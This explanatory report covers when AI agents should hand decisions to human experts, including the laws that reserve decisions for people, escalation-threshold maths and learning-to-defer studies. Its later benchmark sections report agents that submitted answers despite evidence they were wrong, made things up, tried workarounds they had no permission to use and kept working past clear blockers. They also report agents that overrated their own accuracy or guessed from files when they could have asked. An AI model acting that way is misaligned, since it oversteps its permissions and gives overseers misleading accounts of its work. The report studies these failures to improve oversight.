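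### Why a person should make a contested choice

On a contested question, nobody can show that the expert is more accurate than the agent. One reason to involve a person anyway is that a person can be held responsible. A doctor who recommends holding a patient in hospital can lose her licence if she decides carelessly, and the patient knows whom to challenge. Another is that the affected person is owed a decision based on reasons that someone has weighed. The doctor can ask the patient what he fears about staying, and change her mind. An agent can write an equally fluent explanation, but it loses nothing if the explanation is poor.

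One model could also apply the same disputed priorities to every patient in a hospital group, whereas one doctor's priorities affect only her own patients, who can ask for a second opinion.

Experts are inconsistent too. If 18 physicians would recommend one course and seven the other, a patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. A model that gives the same answer every time at least treats similar patients alike, and a doctor's reasons may only justify a quick judgment after the fact. This is a serious objection to sending every contested case to whichever expert is free, but a weaker one to having people decide at all, because people can also agree on a policy. A company's lawyers could decide once how much liability to accept from small suppliers, and the agent could apply that policy consistently while a named lawyer handled the exceptions.

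A policy suits choices that are the organisation's to make, such as how much commercial risk to accept. It suits the psychiatric case less well because the right choice depends partly on what the patient values, so a person should make that decision with the patient.

### Decisions that the law gives to people

Some laws require a person's involvement even if the agent has an excellent record. They differ in what the person must do.

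California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Even if an insurer's agent matched its physicians 99% of the time, a clinician would still have to make any decision to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

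Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The regulation has applied since 2018. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

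Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily take a process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that the contract exception could apply even when a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments described below, and a company that wants to rely on the new wording should first check whether it has become law.

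Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can supervise them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

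These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. For uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit assessment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

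SB 1120 requires human review before every refusal of care. Article 22 requires a person to make the decision or, under the contract and consent exceptions, to be available when someone objects. Article 14 mostly requires controls that let a competent person intervene at any time. Running the agent again or consulting a stronger model satisfies none of these requirements. The invented supply contracts are probably outside all three, because they are agreements between companies and reviewing them isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. An agent that screened job applicants for the same company could fall under Articles 14 and 22, because screening applicants is a high-risk use and the decisions would affect individuals.

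| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | On cases that experts have judged, most runs are right and the errors scatter | Take a majority vote |
| Errors that runs or models share | The same wrong answer keeps winning the vote | Check against sources, or have an expert take over that kind of case |
| Lack of skill | A stronger model gets right what the agent got wrong | Consult or switch to the stronger model, and send an expert what it also gets wrong |
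| Missing fact | The runs agree, correctly, once someone supplies the fact | Look it up or ask whoever holds it |
| Unclear request | Different readings of the request lead to different answers | Ask the person who made the request |
| Disagreement among experts | Experts who judge the case separately still differ after discussing it | Have a responsible person decide, or have experts set a policy for the agent to apply |
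| Legal requirement | A law calls for human decision or oversight | Give the person the role that the law describes, whatever the agent's accuracy |

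## Setting the threshold for escalation

When an expert is the right remedy for an agent's errors, the company still has to decide how likely an error must be to justify paying for a review. That threshold depends on the cost of a wrong decision, the cost of a review and how often the expert is right.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that the agent is right about a case, C the error cost and r the review cost. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the case goes to an expert who is always right, the cost is r. Escalating is cheaper when r is less than (1 − p)C. Dividing by C and rearranging gives the condition for escalating:

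p < 1 − r/C

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimises the expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.75 if an error costs four times as much as a review, and 0.98 if an error costs fifty times as much.

Real experts make mistakes. If the expert is right about such cases with probability e, escalating costs r for the review plus (1 − e)C for her errors. That is cheaper than letting the agent act when r + (1 − e)C < (1 − p)C, which simplifies to:

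p < e − r/C

A review is worth its price only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than r/C, where r is the price of the review and C is the cost of a wrong decision. A company should measure the expert's accuracy, e, on the kind of case it plans to escalate, because her average over all her work may overstate her accuracy on the difficult cases she would receive.

### What reviews cost in the invented workflow

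Suppose a wrong decision in the invented contract workflow costs €400 and a lawyer's review costs €40. Then r/C is 0.10, and the threshold is 0.90 if the lawyer is always right. The table applies these costs to the groups from the agent's five runs.

| Runs that agree (invented) | Contracts | Agent right | Cost if the agent decides | Cost if a perfect lawyer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 700 | 96% | 28 × €400 = €11,200 | 700 × €40 = €28,000 |
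| Four | 200 | 80% | 40 × €400 = €16,000 | 200 × €40 = €8,000 |
| Three | 100 | 60% | 40 × €400 = €16,000 | 100 × €40 = €4,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 89.2% | €43,200 | €40,000 |

Reviewing everything costs slightly less than reviewing nothing, but applying the threshold costs much less than either. The agent keeps the unanimous contracts, because 0.96 is above the threshold of 0.90, and sends the other 300 to the lawyer. The company pays €11,200 for the agent's 28 remaining errors and €12,000 for the reviews, a total of €23,200 per week.

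If the lawyer is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85. The same 300 contracts go to her, but she gets 15 of them wrong, which adds €6,000 and brings the total to €29,200. Reviewing all 1,000 contracts would cost €60,000 (€40,000 for the reviews and €20,000 for her 50 errors), well above the cost of no review.

Contracts on which the agent's runs disagree may also be hard for lawyers. If the lawyer is right on only 88% of them, the threshold is 0.78, and the contracts on which four runs agree should stay with the agent. Sending her all 300 of these contracts would cost €37,600, made up of €12,000 for the reviews, €14,400 for her 36 errors and €11,200 for the agent's errors on the unanimous contracts. Sending her only the 100 on which three runs agree would cost €36,000, made up of €4,000 for the reviews, €4,800 for her 12 errors and €27,200 for the agent's 68 errors on all the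 other contracts.

The company may not be able to tell whether a group is above or below the threshold, because even with 500 checked contracts, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. But a mistake this close to the threshold costs only €1,600 a week. A better estimate is worth more when the group is large and its accuracy could be far above or below the threshold.

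### What a biased estimate does

Suppose the software overestimates p, the agent's chance of being right, by μ on every case. It then escalates when p + μ is below the threshold, which is the same as lowering the threshold by μ. If it underestimates p, μ is negative and the effective threshold rises. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger bias in either direction raises the expected cost.

In the contract workflow, the cost rises in jumps because the contracts fall into only three groups. If the lawyer makes no mistakes, overestimating the agent's accuracy by 5 points changes nothing. Overestimating it by 12 points lowers the effective threshold from 0.90 to 0.78, so the agent keeps the contracts on which four runs agree and the weekly cost rises from €23,200 to €31,200. Underestimating it by only 7 points is more expensive, at €40,000 a week, because it sends all 1,000 contracts to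 the lawyer and most of them are unanimous.

Overestimating the expert's accuracy raises the threshold. If a company believes its lawyer is right on 95% of the harder contracts but the true figure is 88%, it will set the threshold at 0.85 instead of 0.78 and send her 200 contracts more than it should.

The company can cancel the bias by moving the threshold if the bias is the same on every case. But if the agent is overconfident about settlements and underconfident about renewals, no single adjustment works, and the company needs a separate estimate for each type.

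### Learning where the expert is better

An expert's accuracy also varies from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass these patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patients would do better with the uncertain model.

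Madras and colleagues replaced Chow's fixed penalty for each refusal with the decision-maker's loss on that case. They show that learning to defer reduces to the fixed-penalty method when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, for instance because she is always right. Learning to defer can also account for bias. If a doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly synthetic data because real expert decisions were hard to obtain.

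*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds "defer" to the answers a model can choose. Training rewards the model for the right answer on every example, and also for choosing "defer" on examples the expert got right. The paper proves that, in the ideal case, a model trained this way defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Adding a charge for each review gives the rule p < e − r/C again, but p and e can now differ from case to case.

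In the contract workflow, the lawyer is right on 88% of the harder contracts. Suppose that the 200 contracts on which four runs agree include 100 about liability, where she is right 98% of the time, and 100 about technical specifications, where she is right 78% of the time. The agent is right on 80% of both. The company would leave all 200 with the agent if it used her average, but with a separate figure for each subject it would send her the liability contracts. It would spend €4,000 on reviews to prevent 18 errors that would cost €7,200, lowering the weekly cost from €36,000 to €32,800.

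Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together. In their example, the expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and fits neither, whereas one trained with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A company that buys its agent usually can't retrain it, so the company can train only the deferral rule.

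Even that requires past cases with the agent's answer, the expert's answer, and a correct answer from a source other than that expert. In medicine, a biopsy can supply the correct answer. For contracts, the company might have two other lawyers judge the case together. If the company counts the reviewing lawyer's own decision as correct, e is 1 by definition and the software can never learn where she is weak.

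### Tests against doctors' decisions

The most detailed clinical evidence comes from CoDoC, a system that researchers at Google and DeepMind built for breast cancer and tuberculosis screening. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses only the score the model gives each image (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*). It estimates from past patients how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they are right more often. The clinicians then read those images as usual, without seeing the model's output.

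The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram there, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Method | Cancers detected | Women without cancer cleared | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third if necessary | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
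| CoDoC, deferring to the usual two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to the usual two readers, it detected about as many cancers as they did alone, with about a fifth fewer false alarms and a third of the work. (The paper's summary gives 25% fewer false alarms, more than these percentages imply.)

Deferring to one reader is harder to judge. Dvijotham and colleagues call the result more accurate than double reading, but their tests allowed a detection rate to be up to five percentage points lower before counting it as worse. According to the table, this version would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers, but it would also produce about 100 fewer false alarms and require far less reading. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

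The tuberculosis test shows that deferral doesn't help every model. Radiologists and five commercial models read chest X-rays from screening centres in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the models, but not for the two best. The researchers then allowed the deferral rule up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test data, but it still barely improved on those two models alone. A company can run this check on its labelled cases before it builds a deferral system. If a rule fitted to the answers can't beat the agent alone, the agent's confidence score won't identify the cases where an expert would do better.

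All these results are simulations based on past readings, and nobody's care changed. CoDoC also predates the current generation of language models.

Learned deferral doesn't always beat simpler choices on newer data. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real readings of 324 chest X-rays, pooling the readings because different radiologists had read different images. The model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and learned deferral between the two 92.0%. When the system could also choose to show the radiologist the model's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a radiologist. That gain is surprisingly large and comes from a small set of images, so the study needs to be replicated.

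Other studies suggest that a good deferral rule can save experts a lot of time. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) reports that adding a measure of the model's uncertainty cut the share of patients deferred for suspected fluid around the lungs from 69% to 36%. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, stayed at 0.96. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist assessments for staging liver scarring. The model was better than radiologists at detecting early scarring but worse at diagnosing cirrhosis.

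Some newer designs that use language models don't account for the expert's errors. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that passes questions from a small model to a larger one and then to a person. The system minimises the sum of the chance of an uncorrected error, a charge for computing and a charge for each question sent to the person. In the contract workflow, the charge for each review would be 0.10, which is the review cost divided by the error cost. On general and medical questions, the system was in most cases more accurate than a single model and reduced costs. But the charge for sending a question to the person is the same whether or not they are likely to answer correctly.

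In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024), a language model looks for disorders in medical reports and defers to a clinician when the probability it gives a diagnosis is closest to 50%. The clinician also receives the model's best reason for and against the diagnosis. This may help her decide, but the choice of cases again depends only on the model's confidence. The evidence that software can learn where an expert is weak therefore comes mainly from medical images.

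The value of e that the software learns can also go out of date within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. Overall accuracy may have fallen less, since these figures leave out patients with the disease. Still, if the lawyer's accuracy on the harder contracts fell from 95% to 88% over a working day, then by the end of the day the agent should keep the contracts on which four runs agree. The paper also presents a system that tracks the expert's recent results and adjusts how much it defers. It did better than ordinary learned deferral in tests, but the experts were simulated.

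### What the formula leaves out

Using a single error cost assumes that all mistakes are equally expensive. In the contract workflow, wrongly refusing to sign might cost €80, because the supplier can ask again next week, while wrongly signing might cost €2,000, because the company can't withdraw. If the lawyer is always right, the threshold is 0.50 for "don't sign" and 0.98 for "sign". If the agent is equally accurate on both answers within each group, the lawyer should see every contract the agent would sign and none it would refuse.

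Making an action reversible can take less work than reviewing it. If the company holds each approved contract for a day before sending it, someone who notices a mistake can still stop the contract from going out. Mistakes then do less harm, so fewer contracts need a lawyer.

Another approach, described in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), is to train the model with a penalty for wrong answers. Raising the penalty cut a small model's wrong answers on mathematics problems from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then left about a third of the problems unanswered. Unlike a threshold in the surrounding software, a penalty fixed during training can't be adjusted for the value of each contract.

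Rare, severe harm causes a deeper problem. If a mistake about one type of contract would cost €400,000 and the lawyer never makes mistakes, the threshold is 0.9999. To be 95% confident that the agent is that reliable, the company would have to test it on about 30,000 labelled contracts of that type and find no errors. No realistic test could therefore justify leaving such contracts to the agent. Under the formula, a certain loss of €400 is also as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €400,000, although a small company might not survive the larger loss.

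High stakes don't automatically favour the expert. As the error cost grows, r/C approaches zero and the rule becomes p < e, which gives the case to whoever is more likely to be right. On the unanimous contracts, the agent is right 96% of the time, so deferring to a lawyer who is right 95% of the time would add errors at any error cost. If the danger is signing a bad contract, requiring both to approve makes more sense. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 4% of bad contracts and the lawyer 5%. If their errors were unrelated, only 0.2% of bad contracts would pass both. Their errors are probably related, so the real figure would be higher. Requiring both approvals would also make the company refuse more good contracts.

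Losses that fall on other people are easy to leave out. Suppose a wrong decision costs the company €400 and a small supplier another €2,000. If the lawyer is always right, the threshold is 0.90 when the company counts only its own loss and about 0.98 when it counts both. At the higher threshold, even the unanimous contracts should go to her. The formula doesn't determine whether the supplier's loss should count, and a company that chooses its own threshold has a reason to leave it out. The same conflict arises in screening, because the hospital saves reading time while the patient is harmed if a cancer is missed.

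The review cost should include delay. Saketos and colleagues replace r with the full cost of sending one more case to the expert, including the extra waiting, so their threshold falls as the queue grows. If waiting for a lawyer costs the company €50 per contract, the full cost of a review is €90, and the threshold with a perfect lawyer drops from 0.90 to 0.775. The contracts on which four runs agree should then stay with the agent. Counting delay as a cost works for supply contracts, but not for an emergency, where a correct answer that arrives too late is an error.

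### When a fixed rule is better

A fixed rule for a type of case, such as a reserved subject, works best when the type already explains most of the difference between the agent and the expert. At the costs used here, sending a lawyer all 40 settlements from the earlier invented test costs €1,600 and prevents 17 errors that would cost €6,800 in total. Sun and colleagues' results give this some support, because their system did just as well when it was given only the condition to detect, without any information about the image or the model's answer.

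For the new supplier agreements in the same test, escalation should depend on the estimated probability of error in each agreement. The lawyers got only four more of the 60 right than the agent did, so a fixed rule of sending them every agreement would cost €2,400 and prevent errors worth €1,600. But suppose the agent's runs disagreed on 20 of those agreements, and a lawyer who read only those 20 got six more of them right than the agent did. The review would then cost €800 and prevent errors worth €2,400.

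A fixed rule is also safer when the company has no reliable probability estimate, as with a new kind of contract, a type with few labelled cases, or one where the agent repeats the same mistake on every run. It can also help with severe harm that is too rare to measure, but only if someone can describe the dangerous cases in advance. For example, "any contract with unlimited liability" is a usable rule, unlike "any contract that could ruin the company".

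If a law or company policy reserves a decision for a person, that person makes it at any value of p. A high p also does not oblige a person to follow the software. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a clinician has no legal duty to follow an AI system merely because it is more accurate on average. Any such duty would also depend on whether the system is lawfully approved, endorsed by the institution, suited to the case, and able to give results that the clinician can interpret.

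A company can use both methods by first setting aside the reserved types and then applying a threshold to the rest. For each remaining type with enough labelled cases, it can use separate values of p, e and the error cost.

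## Whether agents ask for help when they should

Software can apply a threshold only where it has an estimate to check against that threshold. Suppose an agent reads in a contract that the parties later signed an amendment, but the amendment isn't in the folder. No score from before the run reflects the missing amendment, so a person will hear about it only if the agent asks. An agent that asks too little guesses what the amendment contains and carries on, while one that asks too much sends people questions it could have answered from the files.

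### The threshold an agent applies by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how high the chance of being right has to be before a language model will act on its prediction. They gave eight language models cases from records of human decisions and asked them to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model that showed how accurate the obvious prediction was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the language model chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

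The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. The implied threshold is the accuracy at which this line gives an escalation rate of 50%. The right-hand column below uses the rule p < 1 − r/C to calculate the ratio of an error's cost to a review's cost that would make this threshold the best one.

| Model | Implied threshold | Error cost divided by review cost |
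|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A model with a threshold over 100% would, according to the line, escalate more than half its cases even if its predictions were always right. The line is a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

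The models had not been told about costs at this stage, so most of these thresholds would suit some company. But neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so a company that switches models can change its escalation policy without noticing. In the invented contract workflow, an error costs ten times as much as a review. An agent with GPT-5-nano's threshold would send the lawyer the 300 contracts on which runs disagree, which is the cheapest policy if she makes no mistakes. An agent with GPT-5-mini's threshold would keep all 1,000 contracts, because it is 60% accurate even on the hardest group. The weekly cost would then rise from €23,200 to €43,200.

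DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and compared each model's new escalation rate with its earlier ones to infer how accurate the model assumed it was. The average inferred estimate ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on comments. The method is indirect, since removing a hint may change a model's behaviour for reasons other than its confidence.

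Six of the models also had to predict whom a person would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash. Without a hint, they passed 71% to 100% of these dilemmas to a person. This is mildly encouraging, because Chandak and colleagues found that models repeatedly give the same recommendation on questions that divide physicians, and a model with stable answers might still hand over the choice when it has the option. But most of these six models escalate often in general. The exception, Qwen3.5-9B, escalated 71% of the dilemmas and predicted the person's choice correctly only 52% of the time, so ordinary uncertainty could explain its escalations.

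### What prompts and training changed

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how bad errors are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which means the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also let two models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected loss, given the accuracy stated in the hint.

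| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it was both given the costs and allowed to reason. Either change alone helped GPT-5-mini, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one in eight cases, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

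Training removed almost all of these mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model chose correctly in every test except one borderline case. The tests covered six cost ratios, from 2 to 50, and included the film ratings, which the model had not been trained on.

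When the researchers removed the hints, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. Its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. This overstates how well it judged, because a wrong estimate can still lead to the right choice. If an error counts as 50 times as bad as a review, the model should escalate whenever accuracy is below 98%, so a model that invents a figure of 80% will still rightly escalate a case whose true accuracy is 60%. When an error counts as only 4 times as bad, the estimate matters more, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

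The training therefore taught the model to apply a rule, but not to estimate when its own answers were likely to be wrong. A company that already has a probability for each group of cases has little use for such training, because ordinary software can compare two numbers without error. Training an agent to form its own estimate during a task would be more valuable, but this experiment didn't attempt that.

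### Noticing that information is missing

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps that only someone else can fill. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each of 150 software repair tasks and 150 SQL database queries. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing, as when a query counts "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". In 36%, the request has several reasonable meanings because, for example, "the Middle East" can cover different sets of countries. In the remaining 22%, the instructions contradict each other. For instance, one query asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

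Most gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. In the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A company that lets its agent ask questions only at the start would miss most problems of this kind.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague at any time. This colleague is a language model that compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question clearly concerns one of them, the agent receives the missing information, and otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which has two parts:

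- Precision is the number of useful questions divided by the number of questions asked.
- Recall is the number of gaps the agent resolved divided by the number of gaps in the task.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a contract in the invented workflow has four gaps. The agent asks five questions, and three of them resolve one gap each. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its Ask-F1 is 67%. An agent can't raise its score much by asking about everything. In Trinh and colleagues' example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps out of five, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

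The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
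| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The fall is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore have asked all but one of the necessary questions in many of its failed SQL attempts.

The models also went wrong in different ways. On SQL tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per task. More than half were useful, but it resolved only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task. About a third were useful, and it resolved 59% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on SQL (57.5%) and the worst on software (29.9%), where only about a quarter of its questions were useful. A model's record on one kind of work therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will ask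 too few or too many questions on another.

Agents didn't always ask for help when they noticed a problem. Trinh et al. used a language model to classify the failures on SQL tasks. It found 20 in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up while the colleague was available to ask. In eight of those, the agent submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong.

These scores probably make asking look harder than it would be in an office. The simulated colleague rejects broad questions and answers at most one gap at a time, whereas a lawyer who heard a vague question might guess what the agent needed. The test is also too easy in one way. Every task has at least three gaps, so an agent that always asked a few questions would never lose marks for asking about a complete task, even though most of a company's contracts may have no gaps.

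Newer models have done better on some tasks. When it had to ask for help, GPT-5.5 completed 32% of the software tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and 27% of the SQL tasks, up from 17%. Its Ask-F1 across both kinds of task was 53%, the highest of the ten models that Trinh and colleagues list. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 27% of tasks, compared with 24% for its predecessor, but had a slightly lower Ask-F1. The list doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

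Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that concerned a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks of the same kind, the trained model asked more useful questions, found more gaps and completed more tasks. A model trained only on SQL also improved on software repairs, and one trained only on software repairs improved on SQL, though by less. This suggests the models learned something general about when to ask.

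The size of the penalty reflects an assumption about how valuable people's time is. Based only on the points for single questions, asking raises the expected score whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being useful. The final reward makes asking worthwhile at even lower odds. A firm whose questions go to a senior lawyer would want a larger penalty.

### Stopping when the work cannot go on

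An agent may also need help because something outside its control blocks the work. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable software repairs and broke the computing environment in one of twelve ways. In one version, the folder the agent has to edit belongs to an administrator, and the agent has no permission to change it. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, consists of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps by eight models.

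For almost every fault, the researchers wrote down what an agent would have to see before it could conclude that it was stuck. With the locked folder, the agent would have to try an edit and be refused, then either check who owns the folder or try to change the permissions and be refused again. A program marked the step at which each run had produced that evidence, so the researchers could distinguish agents that gave up too early from those that carried on for too long.

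Six of the faults required outside help. Agents gathered enough evidence to determine this in 98.6% of runs, usually within about eight steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs used up all 80 steps. Some agents may not have concluded from the evidence that they needed help, and others may have recognised this and kept trying.

Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an extra tool that ends the run and files a request for help, and told the agents to use it for lasting faults. Among pairs of runs in which the agent gathered enough evidence to stop both times, the share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The number of calls the agent made after gathering that evidence fell from 39 to 17.5. Some agents also tried workarounds they had no permission to use, always after they had enough evidence to stop. The tool made these attempts much rarer.

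Even without the tool, the agents could have stopped honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified. Many did not, so the possibility of stopping wasn't enough. But the agents received the tool and the instruction together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

| Model | Ran out of steps without the tool | Ran out of steps with the tool | Asked for help when it had the tool |
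|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

The two Qwen models seldom ran out of steps because they usually submitted unverified work instead. A company that checked only for agents running out of steps would therefore not notice a problem with these two. They also used the new tool the least.

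The tool also led a few agents to give up too soon. One temporary fault cleared after two failed calls. In 10 of the 816 runs with this fault and the tool, the agent asked for help and left the repair empty, although another attempt would have worked. Nine of the ten runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra. Its success rate on the two temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though the drop wasn't significant under the paper's strict test.

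For Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor outside the model. The monitor tracks error messages and the agent's attempts to recover. When these match a pattern, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, it reminds the agent to review what work is still possible and offers a partly completed request for help, but the agent can still carry on.

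The researchers tried the monitor on 102 tasks they hadn't used to design it. When the agent asked for help, this started a script to repair the environment, and the agent then continued. The share of blocked runs with a valid request rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Performance on tasks without a fault stayed about the same. But the agent still made no valid request in more than half the blocked runs. A monitor that could itself stop the run and contact a person would have caught any of those runs that matched its pattern, but it would also have interrupted runs where the pattern was misleading.

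### When other files replace the person

Agents may not ask for help if they can find something that looks like an answer. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write configuration files for GEOS, a program that simulates rock and fluids underground. They deleted 89 values from the written briefs for eight tasks in a milder version of the test, and 184 in a harsher one. The agent could ask a supervisor, another language model that had the full brief.

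The agent asked only two questions in 64 trials. In half the trials, its instructions said that questions took up the researcher's time and that it should work out the values itself where possible. In the other half, the instructions presented guessing and asking as equally acceptable. The agent asked one question in each half, so the discouraging instructions don't explain why it asked so rarely.

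Instead, the agent searched the examples that come with GEOS, reading or searching files 142 to 404 times per set of eight tasks. Ho and colleagues checked one task and found 15 of its 26 missing values in those examples. They conclude that the agent used the examples as an easier substitute for asking the supervisor.

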